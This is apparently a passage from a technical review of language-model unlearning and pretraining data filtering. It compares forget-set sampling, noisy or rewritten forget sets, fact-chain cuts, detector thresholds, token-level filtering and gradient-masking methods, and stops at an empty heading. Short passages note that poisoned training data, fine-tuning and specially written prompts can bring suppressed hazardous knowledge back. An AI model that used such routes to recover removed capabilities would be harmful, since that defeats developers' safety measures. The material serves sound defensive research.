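Unlearning with five per cent of the forget set lowered accuracy about as much as using the whole set. It did little extra harm to general knowledge, and slightly less harm than the whole set when NPO was used on biology. On MUSE, which tests whether a model can still recite news articles or the Harry Potter books, unlearning with small samples also removed most of the model's word-for-word memory of the text.

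The smaller samples needed longer training. With RMU, 1% of the biology data took more than 70 epochs to match one epoch on the full set. That is over 70% as much text to process, so using a small sample reduces the developer's work in finding data but saves little computation.

Pal and colleagues also tried choosing the sample by how large a gradient each text produced, how far it lay from the centre of its cluster, or how well the model had memorised it. None of these methods clearly beat random choice, so a developer who wants to suppress a broad subject may gain little from ranking the relevant documents.

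They attribute most of the unlearning effect to a few words. They had a language model extract the words most relevant to biosecurity from each sample, then unlearned those words alone with RMU for 300 epochs. This produced most, but not all, of the drop in accuracy. When given the start of a passage from the forget set, models unlearned on the full set, the sample or the keywords all continued it with nonsense.

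Unlearning only a sample of the harmful data had one clear drawback. Pal and colleagues fine-tuned the NPO models on up to 600 mathematics problems or news stories, all unrelated to bioweapons or hacking. Some of the hazardous knowledge returned, and in some tests, such as biology after training on mathematics, more of it returned, and faster, in models that had unlearned only a sample. Missing part of the harmful data may therefore do harm that an evaluation straight after unlearning doesn't detect. Attacks using specially written prompts recovered about as much from these models as from those that had unlearned the full set.

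Pal and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on how similar the texts in a forget set are, and that it might shrink considerably if the texts were independent. Papers about viruses share vocabulary and ideas, so unlearning some of them affects the rest. Separate falsehoods are less alike, so unlearning a false birthplace for Mandela might not remove a false employer for someone else. TOFU, with its invented authors, would test this better, but Pal and colleagues left it out because they consider its statistical test too insensitive to compare methods.

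### Damaged copies of the forget set

A developer may also find only part of a document, or a paraphrase of it. In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used altered versions of WMDP's biology texts to unlearn the original knowledge. They masked random tokens, had the model rewrite the texts, or had it rewrite them with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies machine-written text.

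| Forget set, with RMU | Accuracy on hazardous biology | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 63.9 | 58.1 |
| Original texts | 32.3 | 56.9 |
| 30% of tokens masked | 33.8 | 56.3 |
| Rewritten | 31.4 | 56.8 |
| Rewritten with a watermark (KGW) | 31.3 | 56.9 |

None of this noticeably weakened unlearning unless more than about 30% of the tokens were missing or the watermark was so strong that it made the text clumsy and repetitive. Wang and colleagues again attribute the result to important words, most of which remained in the altered texts. In one passage, 94.5% of them remained after rewriting. Unlearning these words alone worked about as well as unlearning the full texts.

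They also report that the errors of models unlearned on damaged and original texts overlapped by more than 93%, and conclude that the models had lost the same knowledge. The overlap is less striking than it looks because each model got about two thirds of the questions wrong, so even unrelated errors would overlap by about two thirds.

In their test on the Harry Potter books, unlearning rewritten passages with NPO eliminated almost all word-for-word recall, as unlearning the originals did. But MUSE also measures whether an outsider can tell that a text was in the training data, with zero as the ideal score. The score was −57.5 before unlearning, −42.1 after unlearning the original text, and −53.4 after unlearning the rewritten text. With the rewritten text, the books remained almost as detectable as before unlearning, so a substitute text can apparently stop a model from reciting the original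 without removing much of the original's influence.

### What happens to the data left out

Goel et al. and Pal et al. both leave most of the harmful data out of the forget set, but they treat the remainder differently. When Goel et al. identify 10% of the poison, the other 90% goes into the retain set, and most of the methods train on it. When Pal et al. sample 5% of the biology papers, they set the other 95% aside. Their retain set is general text, so training on it doesn't reteach the model the hazardous material, and suppression can spread from the sample to the rest of the subject.

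Dampening never trains on the retain set and handled leftover poison well, which supports this account. But RELOAD trained on leftover poison and still succeeded, so leftovers don't always undo a repair. A direct test would be to add the unused biology papers to the retain set and see whether a 5% sample still works.

The two experiments also have different goals. Scrambling everything the model knows about a subject is enough for WMDP, but corrective unlearning requires restoring the right answers, which scrambling can't do. For false facts, no one has tested whether a 5% sample would restore the true answers.

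A developer repairing a language model can often avoid the leftovers. Suppose that a web corpus of 365 million passages still contains sixty false ones that the search missed, and that the developer draws 10,000 passages at random as the retain set. The expected number of false passages among them is

$$10{,}000\times\frac{60}{365{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.0016,$$

so the chance of including even one is about 1 in 600. Retraining on the whole corpus would include all sixty. The risk is greater with a small fine-tuning set. If 10% of its examples are bad and the developer has found four fifths of them, a retain set of 10,000 would contain about 200 bad examples. It would then be safer to use text from a trusted source, as WMDP does with Wikipedia.

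### Facts that follow from other facts

Even finding every passage that states a fact may not be enough to make a model forget it, because the model may be able to infer it from other facts. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Harry Potter. A model that has unlearned that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still know that Arthur is the father of both.

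The DUMIC method looks for chains of facts that connect the two ends of the target fact, here Ron and Ginny. It starts with Ron, asks the model for related facts, and follows each person or thing mentioned until it reaches Ginny or hits a length limit. It also reads candidates from the model's internal activations, which reveal some connections that don't appear in its answers. A second model then checks whether each chain implies the target fact.

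Unlearning every fact in every chain would destroy a great deal of harmless knowledge, although breaking a chain takes only one missing fact. DUMIC therefore selects the set of facts *C* with the lowest total cost that breaks every chain,

$$C^{*}=\arg\min_{C}\sum_{t\in C}u(t)\quad\text{such that every chain contains a fact in }C.$$

Here $u(t)$ is the model's confidence in fact *t*, used as a proxy for how much is lost by removing it. Suppose the model is 90% sure that Arthur is Ron's father and 80% sure he is Ginny's, and 70% sure that Molly is Ron's mother and 95% sure she is Ginny's. The cut with the lowest total removes the weaker fact from each chain, Arthur as Ginny's father and Molly as Ron's mother, for a total of 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. If several chains share a fact, removing it may break them all.

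Wang, Niu and colleagues tested this on 100 facts that two large open models knew and could derive in many ways. They unlearned the target facts alone, with the minimum cut, or with all the supporting facts the search had found. The table gives the results with NPO and no retain loss. A chain scores 1 if the model gets any fact in it wrong after unlearning. Otherwise, the score depends on how far the model's confidence in the chain's weakest fact has dropped.

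| Model | Facts unlearned | Chains broken or weakened | Neighbouring answers unchanged | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100 (targets) | 0.794 | 0.889 | 0.896 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 236 (minimum cut) | 0.926 | 0.777 | 0.882 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 616 (all supporting facts) | 0.965 | 0.647 | 0.878 |
| Gemma4-31B | 100 (targets) | 0.568 | 0.897 | 0.746 |
| Gemma4-31B | 232 (minimum cut) | 0.700 | 0.900 | 0.712 |
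| Gemma4-31B | 639 (all supporting facts) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The perfect score in the last row is meaningless because a wrong answer counts as a broken chain, so a model that can no longer answer such questions scores perfectly. Unlearning the minimum cut avoided this collapse and still broke more chains than unlearning the targets alone.

The first row is perhaps more surprising, because unlearning only the targets already broke or weakened most of Qwen's chains, even though the forget set didn't include the supporting facts as such. Some of the targets may be links in one another's chains, and unlearning may also have spread to related facts, as it did with the biology papers. But this spread is unreliable. When Wang, Niu and colleagues trained only a low-rank adapter on Qwen, as RESTOR did on Llama, unlearning the targets with NPO gave a score of −0.168, meaning the model became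 *more* confident in the remaining chains. Adding the minimum cut raised the score to 0.337.

The minimum cut also gives the method more examples to train on, 236 instead of 100. To check whether this explains the gain, the researchers expanded the target-only set for Qwen to 236 examples and repeated the test with all five unlearning methods.

| Method | 100 target examples | 236 target examples | Targets and minimum cut (236) |
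|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 0.799 | 0.871 | 0.926 |
| GA with retain loss | 0.839 | 0.871 | 0.936 |
| NPO | 0.794 | 0.893 | 0.926 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.555 | 0.716 | 0.883 |
| SimNPO (a variant of NPO) | 0.806 | 0.869 | 0.905 |

The minimum cut did better in every case, so the choice of facts matters. But extra examples account for between a third and three quarters of the original gain, depending on the method. For NPO, they account for 0.099 of the 0.132 improvement. The cut also damaged more neighbouring facts than the expanded target set did in every case. Unlearning the same number of random facts from the same neighbourhood would show how much of the remaining gain comes from general damage to what the model knows about these characters.

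The score also covers only the supporting facts, so it doesn't test whether the model can still state the target, or whether it would have put the chain together when asked. The search for chains misses some, just as a search for documents does. For Gemma, it found 1,376 valid chains, about half of the 2,794 the researchers found in their own map of the books. As the number of targets rose from 50 to 200, the average score on Qwen fell from 0.99 to 0.73, which the researchers think may partly reflect chains the search missed.

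A model can use supporting facts to recover hazardous or private information, but those facts may be helpful when the target is a falsehood. A model that knows Mandela was born in Mvezo, and that Mvezo is in South Africa, can work out the right country once the false answer is gone. The supporting statements to look for are the false ones, such as a passage describing his childhood in Chicago. A search for documents that state his birthplace could miss this passage because it never says where he was born.

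## What happens when harmless data is unlearned by mistake?

A developer worried about missing harmful documents can set the detector to flag more, but it will then flag more harmless documents too. When harmful text is rare, most of the flagged documents will soon be harmless.

Suppose that 10,000 of 100 million documents are harmful. A detector finds 95% of them and also flags 1% of the harmless documents, which sounds like a low error rate. The forget set then contains 9,500 harmful documents and 999,900 harmless ones, so

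$$\text{precision}=\frac{9{,}500}{9{,}500+999{,}900}\approx 0.94\%.$$

If the false-alarm rate falls to 0.01%, the detector flags only 9,999 harmless documents, and precision rises to about 49%. As a rule of thumb, the false-alarm rate must be below the share of harmful documents in the corpus, here one in 10,000, for at least half of the flagged documents to be harmful.

A second check on the flagged documents can remove most of the harmless ones. If a judge model with the same 95% recall and 1% false-alarm rate reads the million flagged documents, it keeps 9,025 harmful and about 10,000 harmless ones, for a precision of 47%. At one document per second, this takes less than twelve days, compared with more than three years for the whole corpus. The calculation optimistically assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, but they may well misclassify some of the same pages.

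### How a false alarm damages the model

An unlearning method acts on everything in the forget set, harmful or not. If a search for the false claim about Mandela's birthplace wrongly flags an accurate page on South African history, gradient ascent makes the model less likely to produce the page's ordinary phrases and correct facts, including facts that thousands of other pages also state. Rezaei and colleagues saw this kind of damage when true sentences shared a passage with false ones. Selecting single informative words to unlearn may protect the model's grammar, but it doesn't protect the correct facts on a harmless page, because those are the informative words.

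False alarms also weaken the training signal from the harmful documents. If all documents are about the same length, a precision of 49% means about half of the forget loss comes from harmless text. The developer could make up for this with a higher learning rate or a larger weight on the forget loss, but *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that both often ruin the model.

Wang and colleagues tested masked and rewritten forget sets, but every text in them was still about hazardous biology, so the results don't show how much wrongly included harmless data a model can tolerate.

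### Facts that other documents also state

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) used a benchmark called DUSK to test whether a fact survives unlearning when many other documents state it. They had GPT-4 invent 120 professors and wrote five documents about them in different styles, such as an interview and a ranked list. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and the other sixty appear in only one each, twelve per document.

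The researchers trained Llama-3 8B on all five documents and then used nine unlearning setups to remove one of them. Ideally, the model would forget the twelve professors found only in that document and remember the sixty that the other four also describe. The forget set therefore has a precision of 17%, since only 12 of its 72 professors should be forgotten. For comparison, the researchers also trained a model on the other four documents alone.

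The scores in the table show how closely the models' answers match the correct ones, with 100 as a perfect match. The last column is an average over six general tests.

| Model | Facts only in the removed document | Shared facts | Facts only in the other documents | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Retrained without the document | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
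| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| GA with retain loss | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 | 39.0 |
| Task vector | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 | 40.3 |
| GA | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| TAU | 27.5 | 33.5 | 50.7 | 35.8 |

The task vector method trains a copy of the model on the document and subtracts the resulting parameter changes from the original. TAU first applies GA to the most strongly memorised texts and then does the same subtraction.

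All nine setups lost at least 24 points on the shared facts relative to the retrained model, and TAU lost 65. RMU and NPO kept the most shared facts, but they also removed the least of the target material. GA with a retain loss still lost 35 points, even though the retain loss trained the model on the other four documents, which contain every shared fact.

Some of this damage comes from the experiment's design. Jeung and colleagues stopped each run at the first epoch in which the score for facts found only in the other documents fell below 70, so every method had to do some harm. They chose this rule to compare methods at similar levels of damage, but the final scores still ranged from 51 to 70. The rule doesn't explain why eight of the nine setups lost a larger share of the shared facts than of the facts found only in the other documents. Repetition evidently didn't protect the shared facts,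 which the model had seen in five documents instead of one.

The general tests barely registered any of this. A developer who checked only those might conclude that the false alarms had done no harm.

### Facts the model never learned

A wrongly flagged page also contains details that the model never learned. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Confess What You Know* that unlearning these details does considerable damage, even though there is nothing to forget.

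Someone who asks a company to make a model forget them can't see which facts the model has memorised, so their request will include some that it hasn't. To imitate this privacy problem, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on TOFU's invented authors but withheld some facts about twenty of them. They then applied GA, without a retain loss, to two forget sets. One contained 100 facts the model had learned, and the other contained those 100 plus 100 it had never seen.

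| After 60 steps of GA | Learned facts only | Unseen facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the learned facts to be forgotten | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Probability of facts about other authors | 0.658 | 0.412 |
| Probability of facts about real authors | 0.063 | 0.004 |

The first two probabilities were about 0.995 before unlearning, and the third was 0.058. Adding the unseen facts hardly improved forgetting, but it greatly increased the damage to everything else. The model's written answers were damaged less than these probabilities suggest. Their overlap with the correct answers for the other authors was 0.609 when the unseen facts were included and 0.640 when they weren't.

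The factor 1 − *p* in GA's gradient, where *p* is a word's probability, helps explain why unfamiliar facts matter so much. The factor is 0.005 for a memorised word with a probability of 0.995, but 0.9, or 180 times as large, for an unlikely word with a probability of 0.1. GA's gradient therefore starts out largest for unfamiliar facts. NPO doesn't correct this at the start, because it then gives familiar and unfamiliar facts the same weight.

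The direction of the push matters as well as its size. Kim and colleagues show that one small step on forget set *F* changes the loss on the retained facts by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{retain}}\approx\eta\left[\frac{|K|}{|F|}\,\langle g_K,g_{\text{retain}}\rangle+\frac{|U|}{|F|}\,\langle g_U,g_{\text{retain}}\rangle\right].$$

Here *K* and *U* are the known and unknown facts in the forget set, each *g* is the average loss gradient for a group of facts, and η is the learning rate. The angle brackets denote the dot product, which is large when both gradients are large and point the same way. When the researchers measured the two dot products throughout unlearning, the one for unknown facts was much larger. They explain that GA can weaken the model's specific memory of a known fact, but the model has no such memory of an unknown fact, so unlearning it changes parameters that the model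 uses for many other answers.

One remedy, CONFS, builds the forget set from the model's own answers. It prompts the model five times for information about a person, and GPT-4o breaks the answers into single facts. Follow-up questions elicit related details, such as the publication year of a book the model mentioned. CONFS then queries the model five more times about each fact and discards any fact that the answers contradict too often.

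Kim and colleagues compared CONFS with two other ways of building a forget set without access to the training data. FreeRecall has a language model write questions and answers about the person, and the RWKU-style method has the model write text about the person. The last row uses the benchmark's own list of what the model had learned.

| Forget set | Share of facts never taught | Rise in retain loss | GA: probability of facts to forget | GA: probability of facts to keep |
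|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeRecall | 91% | 3.53 | 0.540 | 0.527 |
| RWKU-style | 68% | 0.31 | 0.385 | 0.368 |
| CONFS | 54% | 0.11 | 0.372 | 0.621 |
| Exact list | 0% | – | 0.303 | 0.331 |

CONFS gave the best balance with GA, although the model had never been taught more than half of the facts it chose. The rise in retain loss follows the share of unknown facts, as the theory predicts, but the preservation scores in the last column don't. FreeRecall had the most unknown facts and still preserved more than the RWKU-style set. The exact list preserved the least of all, so matching the forget set to the model's knowledge doesn't make plain GA safe. With a retain loss added, the exact list came out ahead, keeping the retained facts at 0.843 compared with 0.781 for CONFS.

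A developer could use the same kind of check on documents flagged by attribution, by asking the model about each document's main claims and excluding from unlearning any document whose claims it hasn't learned. This should work well for a planted falsehood that many passages repeat. But it would wrongly exclude documents that cause an error without stating it, such as the RESTOR passages that damaged answers about people they never mentioned.

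### Predicting the damage in advance

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, asked whether a developer can estimate the damage from unlearning beforehand. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics, drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each topic, and unlearned each set separately from two models. Because the passages were all harmless, the experiment also shows what happens when a forget set contains only harmless text selected by mistake.

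The table gives results for GA on Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers measured the model's perplexity on each kind of text and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions based on the passages.

| Text tested | Perplexity after unlearning, relative to before | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forget set | 4.97× | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Other passages on the same topic | 3.49× | 57.9% | 54.3% |
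| Passages on other topics | 2.31× | 59.0% | 56.2% |

The damage is smaller on text further from the forget set, but it extends even to unrelated topics. NPO and UNDIAL, which trains the model on an adjusted version of its own predictions, did far less damage. They raised perplexity on the forget set itself by only 5% to 65%, though the damage followed the same order across the three kinds of text.

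Su and colleagues then trained simple statistical models to predict the damage to an evaluation set *e* from unlearning a forget set *f*. They expressed it relative to the effect on the forget set,

$$\rho=\frac{\log(\text{perplexity of }e\text{ after}/\text{before})}{\log(\text{perplexity of }f\text{ after}/\text{before})}.$$

A value of 0 means the evaluation set was undamaged, and 1 means it was damaged as much as the forget set. The averages in the table give about 0.78 for passages on the same topic and about 0.52 for other topics. The predictions use 80 features of the two sets of text, such as document length and the distance between their average embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). This distance was the most informative feature, and evaluation sets closer to the forget set were damaged more.

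On a topic held out of training, the best of three predictors explained between 58% and 89% of the variation in damage, depending on the model and the unlearning method. But that predictor was chosen after seeing the results on the held-out topic. A developer would have to choose the one that did best in cross-validation on the other nine topics, and that predictor explained 50% to 87%. With GA on Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the developer would have chosen a random forest, which explained 50%, while a plain linear model explained 75%.

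Ranking forget sets correctly may be enough to decide which ones to worry about, but the paper's figures for ranking accuracy are inconsistent. Su and colleagues report rank correlations of up to 0.93 for GA and 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL in one place, but 0.54 for GA and 0.59 for UNDIAL in a later comparison on Llama that uses the same form of cross-validation. In that comparison, the distance between average embeddings alone reached 0.43 for GA and 0.60 for UNDIAL.

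The predictor also needs training data from 90 earlier unlearning runs for each combination of model and method. For a single repair, unlearning the flagged documents and measuring the damage would be quicker. The simple distance measure needs no such runs, so a developer could use it to find topics close to the flagged set and add more text on those topics to the retain set.

### Leaving out documents that had little effect

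Some flagged documents may have had so little effect on the model that unlearning them achieves nothing. In *When unlearning is free*, Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose leaving such data out. They estimate the influence of every training example, drop the examples with the lowest estimates from both the forget set and the retain set, and run an ordinary unlearning method on the rest.

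The experiments mainly used image classifiers and winning methods from a 2023 unlearning competition. On CIFAR-10, the top-ranked method took 60.7 seconds with the full forget and retain sets. Removing 60% of the forget set reduced this to 53.6 seconds (12% less), and also removing half of the retain set reduced it to 29.6 seconds (51% less). Accuracy on the original sets barely changed, and tests for whether an image was in the training data gave similar results with full and reduced forget sets.

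The large saving therefore comes mostly from the retain set. In the only test of unlearning on text, where the task was sorting Yahoo Answers questions by topic, Kleiman and colleagues removed 7% of the forget set and reduced the time needed by 2%.

Estimating influence can also take far longer than the unlearning it speeds up. The slowest method tested needed 25,537 seconds on CIFAR-10, about seven hours, to save 31 seconds per run, so it would save time overall only after more than 800 unlearning requests. A faster method, which records during training which examples produce small gradients, adds almost no time. A developer who has already used attribution to find harmful data has some influence scores, but these measure influence on one unwanted behaviour, not on the model's general performance.

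When harmless data is flagged by mistake, the possible gain in quality matters more than the time saved. Leaving out documents that taught the model nothing should avoid some of the damage that Kim and colleagues found. But the method could also discard the harmful or false data the developer is looking for. If sixty passages repeat a false birthplace, for example, each has almost no influence alone. Kleiman and colleagues acknowledge that duplicated examples can matter as a group even when each one scores low. A developer would therefore have to group near-identical passages and score each group before dropping anything.

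### Choosing a threshold

A detector usually gives each document a score, and the developer decides how high the score must be before flagging it. Let $C_m$ be the cost of missing a harmful document and $C_f$ the cost of flagging a harmless one. If a document has probability *q* of being harmful, leaving it alone has an expected cost of $qC_m$, and flagging it has an expected cost of $(1-q)C_f$. Flagging is cheaper when

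$$q>\frac{C_f}{C_f+C_m}.$$

If missing a harmful document is 99 times as bad as flagging a harmless one, the developer should flag any document with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. If the two errors are equally bad, the developer should flag only documents that are more likely harmful than not.

Attribution scores aren't probabilities, so in practice the developer compares a few thresholds. Take the same corpus, with 10,000 harmful documents among 100 million, and suppose a detector offers these options:

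| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Harmful documents missed | Harmless documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 0.001% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Middle | 80% | 0.01% | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Loose | 95% | 1% | 500 | 1,000,000 |

Moving from strict to middle avoids 2,000 misses but adds 9,000 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than 4.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. Moving from middle to loose avoids another 1,500 misses but adds 990,000 false alarms, so a miss would have to be at least 660 times as harmful.

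To fill in such a table, the developer can estimate precision by reading a random sample of the flagged documents. With 200 documents and a true precision of 49%, the estimate would typically be off by about 3.5 percentage points. Recall is harder to estimate, because a random sample of 10,000 documents from the corpus would contain only about one harmful document. The developer can get a rough figure by planting known harmful documents and counting how many the detector finds, if the planted documents resemble the real ones.

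The best threshold depends on what the developer does with the flagged documents. If the developer drops a harmless document before training, the model can usually learn the same things from other documents. The loose threshold removes about 1% of the corpus's text, so $C_f$ is close to zero and the loose threshold may well be the best choice. In unlearning, the same million documents would make up 99% of the forget set, and the method would push the model away from them. $C_f$ is then much higher, which favours the strict or middle threshold.

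Missed documents may also do less harm in unlearning than in filtering, because unlearning can leave them out of the retain set, whereas training on a filtered corpus includes all of them.

The rule assigns a fixed amount of harm to each error, which is only approximately true. The harm from one more false alarm probably depends on how many the forget set already contains, but none of these experiments tested this by adding harmless documents to a harmful forget set a few at a time. Filtering can also do harm if the false alarms are concentrated in one useful kind of text. For example, attribution methods mistook refusals for unsafe answers, and dropping those refusals could remove most of the examples that teach the model to refuse.

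## Once the data is located, is it better to unlearn it or to train without it?

A developer can use a list of harmful documents before, during or after training. Before training, the developer can filter the documents out of the corpus. During training, the developer can confine what the model learns from them to a few weights and delete those weights later, or train the model against the documents. After training, the developer can make the model unlearn them or, with detailed enough records, replay the training run without them.

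### Leaving out whole documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to see whether leaving out text on dangerous biology would prevent a model from learning the subject. Their filter has two stages. The first is a blocklist of about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's post on the study. A language model extracted the terms from the papers in WMDP's biology forget set. About 92% of the pretraining documents contain too few of these terms to need further checks. The rest go to a small classifier, which separates documents about the hazardous subject from those that only share its vocabulary. Because a simple word search clears most documents, the classifier needed less than 1% of the computation used for training.

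In the main experiments, O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier only for the last 50 billion tokens of training, which came from higher-quality text. For the first 500 billion, they removed every document that the blocklist flagged. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) puts the precision of this filtering at 44% and its recall at 98%, so more than half of the removed text was harmless. The models still did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense, though using the blocklist alone throughout training lowered MMLU scores slightly. Wrongly flagging harmless documents evidently does little damage when the developer only leaves them out of training.

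A model can score 46% on WMDP's biology questions just by choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues tested for hazardous knowledge with 868 questions that three other models couldn't answer correctly from the choices alone. In a second test, they never showed the model the choices together and instead compared the probability it assigned to each one. Filtered models scored at chance on the second test. On the first, they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge more. Circuit breaking is an unlearning method that, like RMU, scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text.

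Anthropic's filter for text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that it lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, filtering removed a third of the accuracy above chance (2.9 of 8.7 points). It caused no significant loss on tests of harmless capabilities.

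Chen and colleagues also found that a better detector doesn't always make a better filter. Their best classifier on artificial test documents was a large model given written guidelines, though versions of the same model had written those documents. When they added it as a second step after a small fine-tuned classifier, the model trained on the filtered data had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained without any filter. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones used to test the classifiers. A developer should therefore also test a filter by training small models on the filtered data.

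### Leaving out single tokens

A document filter has to keep or drop a whole page, even if the page is about indoor farming and mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in only one sentence. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the tokens about the unwanted topic. The models they could train were too small to show dangerous knowledge, so they tried to remove knowledge of medicine instead while preserving knowledge of biology.

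To label tokens, they used about 600 features of a sparse autoencoder that respond to medical text. They marked tokens that strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the marks to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it on the whole corpus. In one version, the marked tokens stayed in the model's input but didn't count towards the loss, so the model wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, they also replaced each marked token with a placeholder, which removed it from the input.

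Rathi and Radford removed between 3% and 50% of tokens in different runs. For the same loss on medical text, token filtering harmed performance on biology less than document filtering did. They then trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They calculated that an unfiltered model would need only 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with placeholders for the removed tokens, and about 1/30 to match the largest model trained with document filtering. The advantage of filtering grew with model size.

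A ratio of 7,000 makes the effect look larger than the difference in loss does, because loss falls slowly as computation increases. But other tests also showed a large effect. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and they answered common health questions correctly at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. Scores outside medicine hardly changed, apart from a slight drop in biology.

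Token filtering with placeholders also made it easier to teach a model to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

### When the filter makes mistakes

Rathi and Radford tested the effect of bad labels by switching some of them at random. If the classifier is right with probability *a*, and each label is switched with probability *r*, the share of wrong labels is

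$$1-a(1-r)-(1-a)r.$$

The classifier agreed with the original labels 89% of the time, so switching a tenth of its labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. The first few errors made filtering much less effective, and further errors mattered less.

Their remedy is to lower the classifier's threshold until it catches nearly all the medical text, which also removes a great deal of harmless text. A large enough model can learn the other subjects from what remains. In tests on models with up to 521 million parameters, this gave a better balance between forgetting medicine and keeping other knowledge as models grew, though removing more text made every model somewhat worse overall.

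Rathi and Radford tested lowering the threshold with their best classifier, not with the corrupted labels. Lowering it helps if most missed tokens score just below the threshold. It wouldn't correct random label errors or find a kind of harmful text that the classifier doesn't recognise.

Token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse filters than those trained on token labels. A developer who knows only which documents contain harmful text could still use them to train a token filter.

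### Confining the knowledge to removable weights

Anything a filter misses becomes ordinary training data. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence from Souly and colleagues that the number of malicious examples needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow, so a larger model would need a more accurate filter. Their own method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), tries to make missed examples less harmful. It works as follows:

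1. The developer reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. In one experiment, this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units per layer.
2. The developer sorts the corpus into text labelled harmful, text labelled harmless, and unlabelled text.
3. For harmful text, the model makes its predictions as usual, but the training software sets the gradients of all unreserved weights to zero. Only the reserved weights learn from this text.
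4. For harmless text, the software switches the reserved weights off, so the model learns to manage without them.
5. For unlabelled text, training proceeds normally and can change any weight.
6. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Unlabelled harmful text could change any weight, but it mostly changes the reserved ones. Suppose the unwanted subject is Spanish. The labelled Spanish text trains the reserved weights to predict Spanish, so the model also uses them on an unlabelled Spanish story, and they receive a strong gradient. As they get better at Spanish, they probably leave less error for the other weights to correct.

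Shilov and colleagues tested this with children's stories in English and Spanish. Spanish text changed the reserved weights much more than English text did, but it changed the other weights almost as much as English did. The second result seems at odds with how little Spanish the model retained after the reserved weights were removed. The researchers suggest that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size.

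They measured how much Spanish the remaining weights had learned by comparing them with ordinary models trained on known amounts of Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, those 144 million tokens taught the remaining weights about as much as 965,000 tokens would have taught an ordinary model. The share that leaked through was therefore

$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.7\%.$$

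With a filter, this share is 100% by definition. In the largest model tested (64 million parameters), it stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish data unlabelled, while smaller models leaked more.

When 1% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, SGTM removed nearly as much Spanish as a perfect filter would have, and more than a filter that missed the same 1%. But the model's English was slightly worse, about as good as the filtered model's English after 80% of its training.

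A second experiment removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, so biology in articles about other subjects went unlabelled. At any level of general performance, SGTM left the model with less knowledge of biology than filtering did, even when the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental articles. With SGTM, training had to run 5% to 6% longer to match an ordinary model's general performance.

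SGTM therefore addresses the main weakness found in corrective unlearning, where a little missed data could undo the repair. But the models were tiny by current standards, and Shilov and colleagues tested only how well they predicted text, not whether they could answer questions.

### Training against the removed documents

A model trained on filtered data can still learn something about the unwanted subject from the text that remains. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) therefore used some of the removed documents as negative examples. They ranked web documents by medical content and removed the highest-ranked ones, which made up 20% of the corpus. After every 50 steps of ordinary training on the rest, they took one step of gradient ascent on documents from the top 5%.

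The stricter cut-off for gradient ascent makes sense, because training against a harmless document does more damage than leaving it out. Glarou and Jaggi point out this danger, but they didn't vary the classifier's quality to measure it.

When IF-Guide applied gradient ascent to toxic tokens during training, perplexity rose by 19% or more. With DETER, a one-billion-parameter model's loss on ordinary text was only 0.01 higher than an unfiltered model's, which is about a 1% increase in perplexity. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that ordinary training supports useful predictions, while gradient ascent works against medical predictions. They also tried six gentler objectives on a small model, and none better balanced resistance to relearning with general performance.

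Training software uses running averages of past gradients to decide how to update each weight. Glarou and Jaggi kept separate averages for ordinary training and for gradient ascent. In a small model, the loss on biology text rose by 0.57 with separate averages and by 25.6 with shared ones. Sharing also seemed to suppress medicine more strongly, but nearly all of the extra suppression disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning on medical text.

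### How easily the knowledge comes back

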